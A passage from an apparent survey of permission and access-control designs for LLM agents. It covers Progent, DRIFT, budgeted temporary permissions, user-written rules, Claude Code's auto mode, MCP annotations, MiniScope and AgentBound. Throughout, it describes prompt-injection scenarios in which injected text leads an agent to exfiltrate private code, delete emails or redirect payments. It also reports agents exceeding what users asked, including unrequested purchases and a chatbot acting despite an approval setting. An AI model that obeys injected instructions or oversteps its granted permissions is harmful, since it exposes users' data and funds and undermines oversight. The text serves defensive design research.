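Their results by task length support the case for revision. On tasks needing at most two tool calls, agents with a fixed plan did about as well as agents with a changing one. From three calls on, the success rate dropped sharply for fixed plans but held steady for changing ones.

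In a comparison by DRIFT's developers, also with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT let through 1.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and Progent let through 9.4%. On ASB, the figures were 4.8% and 15.8%. Progent did much worse here than in its own developers' tests with GPT-4o, which suggests that its automatic mode depends heavily on the model that writes the policies.

DRIFT has no limit that holds when the model's judgement fails. If an attacker convinces the validator that a payment serves the user's request, the payment runs and DRIFT adds it to the plan. Progent has the same weakness when it uses automatic approval. If it uses automatic refusal or a careful reviewer instead, the attacker would also have to find a harmful call that the existing policy allowed. Xiang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with DRIFT, warn that an attacker who adapts to DRIFT might still mislead its judge.

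Neither system has solved the open-ended tasks that motivate revision. Every defence that Li and colleagues tested on *AgentDyn* (2026) did poorly. Its tasks force agents to change their plans in response to what they find, and CaMeL, whose plan is fixed, completed none of them. DRIFT offered the best balance between utility and security, but Li and colleagues still see a large gap between these defences and what real deployments need.

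### Elastic least privilege: permissions that expire

An expansion in Progent stays in force until a later update removes it, even if the agent needed the permission for only a minute. Parkinson and colleagues propose that extra permissions expire automatically. In their design, an agent has a small set of permanent permissions, called its baseline, and its owner sets an envelope, the most the agent may obtain without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent can obtain temporary permissions without asking anyone, as long as it has enough left in a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much each permission deducts from the budget.

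A ceiling forbids certain combinations regardless of the budget. For example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The program that issues permissions keeps a record of each of these properties for the rest of the session, so an agent that has read private files cannot wait for that permission to expire and then publish what it read.

The cost per minute of the agent's temporary permissions is

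s × Σ h·w

Here w is the power of each permission, which in the example is 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination of three properties. It is 1.5 if one of the properties is present and 3 if two are. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third.

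Suppose a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public repository, where anyone can post issues, so the session already contains untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute. Reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, since writing adds the second property. A careful agent first reads for six minutes to find the fault. It then obtains write permission for six minutes, which brings the total to about 14 units per minute because a second request uses slightly more, and gives up both permissions when it has finished. This uses 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

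In a second scenario, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it:

1. The agent requests access to one private repository per minute. With each request the total cost climbs, from 3.5 units per minute to 49.3.
2. It tries to publish through a pull request. The ceiling refuses, because the session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data.
3. The agent cannot afford a ninth repository. The issuer combines this request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, who sees an agent asking for 22 private repositories while it is supposed to summarise issues.
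4. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories, after 11 to 18 minutes each.

These figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behaviour visible. They haven't tested the scheme with a real agent, and their first open question is whether agents would respond to the costs. A study they cite gives some reason to try it. Across 544 scenarios, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

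The budget produces a different guarantee from Progent's. If e is the total power of the agent's temporary permissions at a given moment, then over any period

∫ e dt ≤ starting budget + refill during the period + extra credit from the owner

With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 per minute, e can total at most 900 over an hour if the owner grants no extra credit. That would allow 15 read permissions, or fewer once the other two factors raise e for each one. The limit holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely, but only if every route to the user's data passes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption, because tools often hold credentials of their own. The limit also depends on each tool being labeled correctly.

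Progent limits which calls the agent can gain without approval, and the budget limits how much extra permission it can hold and for how long. Neither limits the damage from a single permitted call. An agent can disclose a secret within seconds of getting access, so Parkinson and colleagues would apply the ceiling to any permission whose misuse cannot be undone, or require a person to approve each use.

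## The case for letting users decide

Progent asks the user about policy expansions, CapLite asks about recipients the request doesn't name, and DRIFT asks when its judge rejects a call. All three consult the user only as a fallback. The case for letting the user decide first is that the money, messages and data belong to the user, and nobody else knows what the user wants done with them.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a developer's policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The policy would obstruct a traveller who books through a specialist service and be too loose for someone who never wants to share those details. A more careful developer couldn't fix this, because the two users want different things. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports many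 such disagreements among 203 people in the US who were asked what an assistant could share. Participants were almost evenly split on account credentials and employment details, though nearly all agreed about their music listening history.

Users can approve each action as it comes up, write standing rules in advance, or let a model predict their answers from their past choices. Approving each action gives them the most detailed control but takes the most work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Standing rules are supposed to prevent this by settling many decisions at once.

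### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that sorted their inbox and arranged a trip. The participants' tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant proposed these seven on its own initiative, with no attacker involved.

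Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval** (34 people). The participant allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated review** (44 people). A model had judged each action before the study. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules** (35 people). Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

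| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Every design allowed nearly all required actions. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time they saved over per-action approval was too small to be reliable. A longer trial might show a clearer saving, since users write the rules only once.

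The participants' rules left most decisions to prompts. Of the 140 rules that the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

They also approved each of the seven actions more often than people using the other designs did:

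| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
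| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

These approvals account for the whole gap. If people with standing rules had approved each prompted action only as often as the per-action group did, about 61% of the overreach would have failed, slightly more than under per-action approval.

It is unclear why they approved so much. Those who saw prompts for a category may have been more permissive to begin with, since people who had chosen "never" for it saw none, but this can't explain the overall result, which counts everyone. Fatigue doesn't obviously explain it either, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Writing the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

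### Whether an approved action is a failure

Yan defines overreach by what the task required, which is not always what the participant wanted. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may be glad of the suggestion. If the user alone knows what they want, it is hard to call that approval a mistake.

Some of the approvals do conflict with participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should read their private messages without being asked to. On 56 occasions, a participant with an "ask" rule received a prompt for an overreach action after answering "never" to the matching question. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked without much thought.

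The study has other limits. Participants had no real money or messages at stake. The designs differed in several ways at once, including the number of prompts and when people made their decisions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Automated review had an advantage because its model referred every overreach action to the participant, which a deployed reviewer might not do. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. The gaps were slightly larger among the 94 people from the original sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

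Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so a product team that relied on user satisfaction would probably miss the difference in protection.

### Better categories, better defaults

One reply is that Yan's categories were too coarse. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass, so "ask" was sensible. Yan suggests letting the system propose narrower rules based on what users do. For example, if a user repeatedly approves messages to one contact, the system could offer to allow messages to that contact and keep asking about everyone else.

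*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, already supports narrow rules. A user can ask in plain language for the agent to have access to the July calendar, and a model turns the request into a formal permission that the user can correct. But narrow permissions accumulate, and the user has to keep track of overlaps, because removing one permission may leave the same access in place through another. Yan also cites a test with simulated users of Janus, an experimental permission system in which an assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. The test showed that such a rule may not fit a later case.

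Narrower categories also have to separate the actions a user wants to allow from those they don't. A spending limit would not have worked in Yan's study, because the ride cost more than either the insurance or the lounge pass, so any limit high enough for the ride would have permitted both extras. The relevant difference was that the user had asked for the ride. A standing rule could allow only purchases the user asked for, but then something would have to interpret each request, which is the job of a per-task policy.

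Coarse categories don't fully explain the preference for "ask". Both private-data actions in the study were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They couldn't know what requests would come later, and many evidently preferred to wait. Participants had also answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases, a participant answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but in only 11 of those did they choose the matching rule. This suggests that people hesitate to commit to "allow" or "never" even when they have a settled preference, though two examples are weak evidence of one.

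Defaults look more promising. The study's interface had nothing preselected. If it had preselected "never" for private data, and everyone had kept that setting and otherwise behaved the same, the 36 private-data actions that ran would have failed. Standing rules would then have blocked 54.3% of overreach, about as much as automated review. However, the developer who chose the default would have made the decision, with the user free to change it.

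### Connecting "delete" to a tool

A rule such as "never delete" works only if the system enforcing it knows which tools delete things. Yan built a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent discovers a tool, the proxy uses a language model to label what the tool can do, based on its name, description and list of arguments. If several of the user's rules apply to a call, the proxy applies the strictest one.

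Yan compared the model's labels with those of three human annotators on 100 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The labels matched on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, but the full set of labels matched for only 69%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the model was confident but wrong.

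The labels describe a tool in general, not a particular call, so the proxy can't distinguish a harmless use of a terminal from a dangerous one. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. None of these errors affected the comparison of the three designs, because Yan had assigned and checked each action's category by hand.

### Predicting what the user would say

If people won't commit to rules, a model could learn from their individual decisions. Wu and colleagues collected such decisions about data sharing. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided what data each of its tools could receive. For each item, such as a passport number for a flight booking, they could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or always refuse. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

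Participants often shared too much. Only 18.7% made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the items, and none did so for every item. Even when participants had correctly identified an item as unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive data, but sometimes too careful, withholding Social Security numbers in 46% of the cases where the task needed one.

The prediction system combines two methods. A language model receives the user's past decisions along with details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second program finds people who have made similar choices, as a film recommendation service would, and passes its most confident predictions to the language model as further examples.

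The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident, but the user would have to decide the other three quarters. For a user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%. It rose to 77.7% once the system had seen the user's decisions on one to four requests.

About 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions to share, so a program that always shared everything would be right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than Wu and colleagues' system was without any history. But that program would share every item the user wanted to withhold, while the system wrongly shared 30.6% of those items without a history and 15.2% with a full one.

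The test also included only decisions for which participants had chosen "always" or "never". On average, they chose one of these for fewer than half of the items, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again next time. So the 85.1% accuracy applies to people's firmest decisions, and accuracy on the rest is unknown. Accuracy also varied by participant. The system made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but was right only 49% of the time for one who shared freely in some areas, such as travel, and refused in others, such as finance.

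Because the system aims to reproduce the user's choices, it may learn to share unnecessary data if the user does. The study also covered only data sharing, and a wrong prediction about a payment could do far more harm than one about sharing film preferences.

### What existing agents offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for permissions that can differ from user to user. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Each appears in 11 or 12 of the proposals, but no proposal combines all three. Five, including Conseca and DRIFT, don't let users state any rules and infer them from the request or other context. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those require a new session first.

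They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and found that most offered either frequent prompts or automated decisions over which users had little control:

- ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission, with no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no permissions to set at all.
- The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
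- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automated reviewer that users could turn on or off, but only for all tools at once.

Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and any of them may have changed since. Their findings still weaken the idea that prompts give users control. A user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that the agent always asks.

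### Rules plus automated review in Claude Code

Yan's participants used either standing rules or automated review, but a product can combine them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in its auto mode, which became available to all users in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans, they start in a manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits and commands.

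In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's rules. A "deny" rule takes precedence over an "ask" rule, which takes precedence over an "allow" rule. For example, a user can require a prompt before every git push, the command that uploads code to a shared repository.
2. If no rule matches, it lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder.
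3. A second model, the classifier, reviews everything else. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect unfamiliar systems or appear to follow hostile instructions.
4. After a block, the agent can try another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

This order has exceptions. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let almost everything bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force.

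The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but not the results, so instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. As with Sapien's policy generator, this protection means it lacks information it sometimes needs. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name appeared only in a command's output, the classifier blocks the call because it can't determine what the command would delete. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

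Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue believed this happened to her instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

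Anthropic also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Yan reports that in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, automated review missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

This arrangement requires much less of users than Yan's standing rules did. They can write a few firm rules for the actions they care about most and leave the rest to the classifier. But Anthropic wrote the long default list of what the classifier blocks, and according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an organization can set which repositories and domains the classifier trusts. Most users will therefore work under a policy written largely by other people.

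## The case for dividing the work among platforms, tool providers, developers and users

Anthropic, the user's organization and the user each already write part of Claude Code's policy. Supporters of shared policies want to make such divisions deliberate, so that each party decides the matters it knows most about.

In the refund example, the bank knows that anyone who sends money can write the memo. Costa and colleagues had to infer from AgentDojo's attacks which fields to distrust, but a real bank could declare them. The agent's developer knows whether the agent is supposed to make payments. If the account belonged to a company, its finance department would know which payments need a second signature. Only the user can confirm that the refund is for Dana.

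### What each party knows and gets wrong

The platform here is whoever runs the enforcer, such as the maker of the harness or of a gateway between agents and tools.

| Party | Knows | Can enforce | Incentive | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The tool's effects and where its data comes from | Limits inside the tool and on access to its service | Make the tool work for every customer | Requests too much access, or describes the tool poorly |
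| Developer | The agent's purpose | Which tools the agent receives, and fixed rules | Have tasks succeed | Connects broad tools and credentials from the start |
| Organization | Which data is confidential and who may receive it | Rules for all its agents | Avoid leaks and liability | Sets a rule too loosely, or blocks ordinary work |
| User | What the task is for | Approval or refusal | Finish the task quickly | Approves a request without understanding it |
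| Platform | Every tool and call in the session | The check on each call | Support many tools with few interruptions | Leaves a route around the enforcer |

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents are useful because they can do many things, and this tempts developers to make the mistake of giving them broad access at the start. The paper distinguishes five levels at which somebody has to set limits: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what authority a helper agent receives. No party in the table has the information needed to set limits at all five.

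A bad rule also harms some parties more than others. If a tool lacks a permission it needs, its provider gets the complaints, but if it has one it doesn't need, the user bears most of the risk. A security team may face the opposite pressure, since people are more likely to blame it for a leak than for a task an agent couldn't finish. A division of work therefore has to let the parties check each other as well as contribute what they know.

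### Hints from tool providers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the provider of a tool server attach four yes/no annotations to each tool, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post on their design:

- **readOnlyHint**: the tool changes nothing. The default is no.
- **destructiveHint**: its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it. The default is yes.
- **idempotentHint**: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is no.
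- **openWorldHint**: the tool deals with outside parties, so its results may contain untrusted content. The default is yes.

A client, the part of the agent's software that connects to the server, can use these hints to decide when to ask the user before running a tool. It might run a read-only tool without asking but show a warning before running delete_file. In the bank example, send_money would not be idempotent, because a second call sends the money again, but a refund_transaction tool that rejects repeated refunds would be idempotent.

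The Model Context Protocol's specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The provider's honesty is especially important because the default values already describe the worst case, so a hint can only relax how a client treats a tool.

During the original design, one of the protocol's creators asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it. A company can reasonably rely on hints from servers it runs itself, but most clients trust any server the user has installed, whoever runs it.

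Even accurate annotations describe only the tool, so those on send_money are the same whether the agent is paying Dana or the attacker. They also don't enforce anything, and Model Context Protocol's post recommends network controls or a sandbox where a client needs a guarantee. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this arrangement in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which uses the annotations for approval prompts but relies on its sandbox for security.

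Many servers also have no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. When the post appeared in March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### Permissions that services already publish

Online services can contribute by enforcing permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. The service defines permissions called scopes, each covering a set of functions, or methods. The application's developer requests some of these scopes, the user approves them, and the service rejects any call outside the approved scopes.

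Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these published scopes to find the smallest set of permissions for a task. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. An optimization program then chooses scopes by solving

minimize Σ cost(s) · xₛ

where xₛ is 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't. For every call in the plan, at least one selected scope must permit the call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits.

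Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a plan needs methods A and B, and a service offers three scopes:

- Scope 1 permits A and three other methods.
- Scope 2 permits B and a different three.
- Scope 3 permits A, B and three more.

Scope 1 is the narrowest scope that covers A, and scope 2 is the narrowest that covers B, but together they permit eight methods. Scope 3 covers both A and B and permits only five, so the solver selects it. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, an application can reach 24 of the 37 methods through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

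MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't have yet. The user can approve it once, for the session or permanently. In one published example, the user asks the agent to answer an email about next week's event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope asks the user to approve full access to Gmail, including deletion, and the user can refuse. The agent can't avoid the check by contacting Gmail directly, because MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token.

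The service's choice of scopes limits how narrow the permissions can be. Gmail, for example, has 79 methods but only ten scopes. Once a user approves sending, a hijacked agent can send any message to anyone, because MiniScope checks only which method the agent calls. Zhu and colleagues say it could also check recipients, but they left this out by default to avoid overwhelming users with detailed questions.

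Counting methods is also a crude measure of risk. Google Calendar's general scope for reading events permits fewer methods than the scope for reading only public events, so MiniScope ranks the general one as less sensitive. The count doesn't reflect which events each scope can reach, or whether a method deletes events or only reads them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its best solution is unique. If two sets of scopes have the same score, nothing makes the solver choose the safer one. Developers can supply a different scoring formula, but someone then has to judge how harmful each permission is.

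### The provider declares, the user fills in the details

OAuth doesn't help with tools that run on the user's own computer. Many MCP servers are ordinary programs that start with all of the user's permissions, so a map server could read private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to these servers and divides the work of writing the policy between two parties.

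Suppose an agent writes documentation for a software project, using one server for files and another for web pages:

1. Each server's developer supplies a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities the server needs. The file server declares reading and writing files, and the web server declares network access.
2. When the agent starts, the user turns these into specific permissions. The agent may read the project folder, write to one README file and contact one documentation site.
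3. AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that contains only what the user has approved. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't mention, AgentBound stops the run.

If an attacker then persuades the agent to erase the source code and send it to another website, both actions fail because the file server can only read that folder and the web server can't reach the site. In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound also stopped a map server that secretly switched to a different internet address. It didn't stop a time server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through a permitted connection and only the recipient was wrong.

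Server developers have little reason to write manifests before platforms require them, so Bühler and colleagues had a model draft them from each server's code. They posted drafts for 96 popular servers and asked the maintainers to check them. 74% of the requests received no answer and four were still under discussion, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 settled replies, 17 of which accepted the draft. A second check, in which two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers themselves, gives better evidence. The model's version was identical for 28 of them. Most of the differences were capabilities the model had left out, which would make a server fail instead of giving it too much access.

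The replies show what providers can add. One maintainer pointed out that a draft allowed a server to read files, although the server only contacted online services. Another wanted to limit access to the environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) that the server used. The low response rate shows the weakness of relying on providers to do this work voluntarily.

### Who labels the data

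Neither MiniScope nor AgentBound labels data. MiniScope treats everything a service returns as untrusted, and AgentBound controls which files and sites a server can reach but doesn't track what the agent does with their contents. MCP's openWorldHint indicates that a tool's results may contain untrusted content, but it applies to the whole tool. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, and the group working on such proposals is considering whether tools should attach annotations to individual results.

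Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, give the job to tool developers and users. All tool results are untrusted by default. A tool's developer can label its results in one of three ways:

- **Trusted**, for sources the developer can vouch for, such as a verified database.
- **Untrusted**, for sources such as web searches.
- **Transparent**, for tools whose output is only as trustworthy as their input, such as a translator.

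Developers also rate how sensitive each tool is. The main agent sees placeholders such as #DATA0 instead of untrusted data, while a second agent with few permissions reads the actual text. If the main agent tries to put a placeholder into a sensitive call, or to follow instructions from the text behind one, the system shows the user the data and its source. The user can choose to trust that source once, always or never, and the system applies an "always" or "never" choice to later data from it.

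This approach raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed securely from 27.8% to 55.7%, and no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's tools come without labels, so the result provides little evidence of how well real developers and users would assign labels.

A label for a whole source can easily be wrong. Kim and colleagues describe a user who trusts a personal calendar, which lets the agent email its contents without a warning. But outsiders can send calendar invitations, and the Model Context Protocol post cites a demonstrated attack that began with text in a Google Calendar event. The calendar's provider could label invitations from strangers separately from the user's own entries, which most users wouldn't think to do.

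Neither a tool provider nor an individual user knows a company's confidentiality rules. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the organization assign sensitivity labels and write rules centrally. A sidecar, a small program beside each agent, intercepts the agent's messages and tool calls and can allow, redact or block them, or ask the user. Agents cannot reach the central system that holds these rules, so an injected instruction cannot change them. The paper presents this as a reference design, not a finished system.

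### One payment through four layers

When several parties write rules for the same call, the enforcer needs a way to combine them. Progent lets organizations, developers and users each write a fixed policy, in an order of priority, with the model's task-specific policy at the bottom. Take an invented set of rules for the bank account:

```
1. company:   forbid send_money when amount > 200
2. developer: allow list_transactions
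              allow send_money when amount <= 20
3. user:      forbid send_money when recipient == landlord
4. task:      allow send_money when amount <= 100
```

The enforcer checks the company's policy first. If a rule there explicitly allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. If no rule matches, the enforcer moves to the next policy. It blocks the call if no policy has a matching rule.

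The company's rule doesn't apply to a $40 payment to Dana because the amount is below $200. The developer's payment rule covers only amounts up to $20, and the user's rule covers only payments to the landlord. The task policy allows the payment, so it goes through.

Shi and colleagues claim that this arrangement guarantees

A(P_generic, P) ⊆ A(P_generic)

Here P_generic is a fixed policy, P is the task policy, and A is again the set of allowed calls. According to the claim, the two policies together can never allow a call that the fixed policy alone would block. The payment to Dana is a counterexample. With only the first three policies, no rule would match the payment and the enforcer would block it, but adding the task policy allows it.

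The mistake comes from two meanings of "blocked". Used alone, a policy blocks a call if a rule forbids it or if no rule matches. Used as a layer, it blocks only the calls it explicitly forbids and passes the unmatched ones down. If F(H) is the set of calls that a higher policy H explicitly forbids, the published procedure gives

A(H, L) = A(H) ∪ (A(L) \ F(H))

for a lower policy L. The combination allows everything H allows, plus everything L allows that H doesn't forbid. The containment claim is therefore true only if L adds nothing to the calls H already allows, for example because H explicitly forbids all others.

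Progent's own experiment depends on the model-written policy being able to allow calls that the fixed policy does not. On AgentDojo, the fixed policy allowed only harmless read-only tools and forbade nothing. If the model-written policy could only narrow these permissions, as claimed, no agent could have sent a payment or an email. The agents completed such tasks because the model-written policy allowed the necessary calls.

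Under the formula, lower layers also cannot restrict what a higher one allows. Suppose a user's policy forbids paying the landlord, but the developer's policy allows payments up to $20. If the agent tries to pay the landlord $15, the enforcer allows it without reaching the user's rule. The developer might have wanted only to spare users some questions about small payments, but the policy would also override the user's prohibition.

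A lower policy still cannot permit a $250 payment that the company explicitly prohibits, provided the enforcer can distinguish that prohibition from the default response for unmatched calls. This guarantee is useful to an organization that knows exactly what it wants to ban. The proof that revisions cannot add permissions without approval also still holds for the combined policy, because narrowing the task policy never makes it permit more.

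### Other ways to combine rules

One alternative is to let the most restrictive rule win, whoever wrote it. A call then runs if at least one party allows it and nobody forbids it, as in Cedar. A stricter alternative is to require every party to allow the call. This would make the containment claim true. The three methods give different results for the same four policies:

| Call | Progent's layers | Any prohibition wins | Every party must allow |
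|---|---|---|---|
| List transactions | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Pay Dana $40 | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Pay Dana $250 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pay the landlord $15 | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |

If every party must allow a call, the company has to list everything its agents may ever do, including reading the transaction history. That recreates the main difficulty of fixed policies. If a call is instead allowed unless a party prohibits it, the user's rule about the landlord still holds and nobody has to write a complete list. But any party can then block a call that another considers essential. For example, a user who forbids all shell commands could stop a security scan that the company requires.

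Claude Code mostly follows the restrictive approach, since its "deny" rules come first, and so does Yan's proxy. An organization's list of trusted repositories and domains informs Claude Code's classifier instead of directly allowing or blocking actions. The user's rules apply before the classifier, so a user who denies every git push will block even a push to a repository the organization trusts.

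### Providers who ask for too much

Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the permissions their advertised actions needed. Connectors are ready-made links between an assistant and services such as Gmail. Six of them requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when its actions needed permissions covering 32, and its Notion connector requested 32 instead of 13. The interface described the Gmail and calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed changes and deletions.

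The problem extends to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a particular kind of task. *SkillScope* (2026) identified 6,590 over-privileged skills among 68,312, or nearly 10%. Its detector makes some errors, so the count is approximate. Providers may request excess permissions without malice, because asking for everything at once means they don't have to ask the user again when they add a feature.

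Supporters can reply that declared permissions can at least be inspected. Zhu and colleagues found the six connectors because the services publish what each scope allows. Other parties can also reduce a request. MiniScope's solver starts from the agent's plan instead of the provider's request, and when a server declares file access, AgentBound lets the user limit it to a single folder. Kim and colleagues propose a central registry, similar to a mobile app store, that would evaluate tools and their policies before users install them. The registry would need the resources to examine thousands of servers, and everyone would also have to trust its operator.

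### Gaps that nobody owns

Tools can be dangerous in combination even when each party does its part correctly. The calendar attack needed a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. An accurate description of either tool would not have revealed the danger, which arose because the user had both in the same session. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, according to Model Context Protocol's post.

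The same can happen between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of a company's agents may combine across departments. Suppose the personnel department's agent can read salaries and the marketing department's agent can publish web pages. Each department may have approved a sensible policy, but neither is responsible for the connection between the agents. If the agents exchange messages, salaries could end up on the website.

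Rules that depend on earlier tool calls are best enforced by whoever can see the whole session, usually the platform. It could block tools that contact outsiders once the agent has read private data, much like FORGE's rules about past events. To do this, the platform needs providers to declare which tools read private data and which can send it out. If it assumes that every undeclared tool can do both, missing declarations lead to blocked tasks instead of leaks, which at least gives providers a reason to supply them. When several agents work together, Tran and colleagues' sidecars would also check the messages between them.

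A more basic objection is that the comparison with phones doesn't hold. On Android, the operating system's makers define the permissions, each app's developer selects the ones the app needs, and the user accepts them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this works because an app performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent's tasks aren't fixed, so it has no equivalent of the app developer.

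AgentBound offers a partial answer by applying Android's permission model to the tool server instead of the agent. A map server has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the network addresses it needs without knowing what any user will ask. The user, or a model that writes the policy on the user's behalf, still has to decide which of the permitted calls the current task requires.

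## Can people write and maintain permissions? Evidence from Android, SELinux and cloud services

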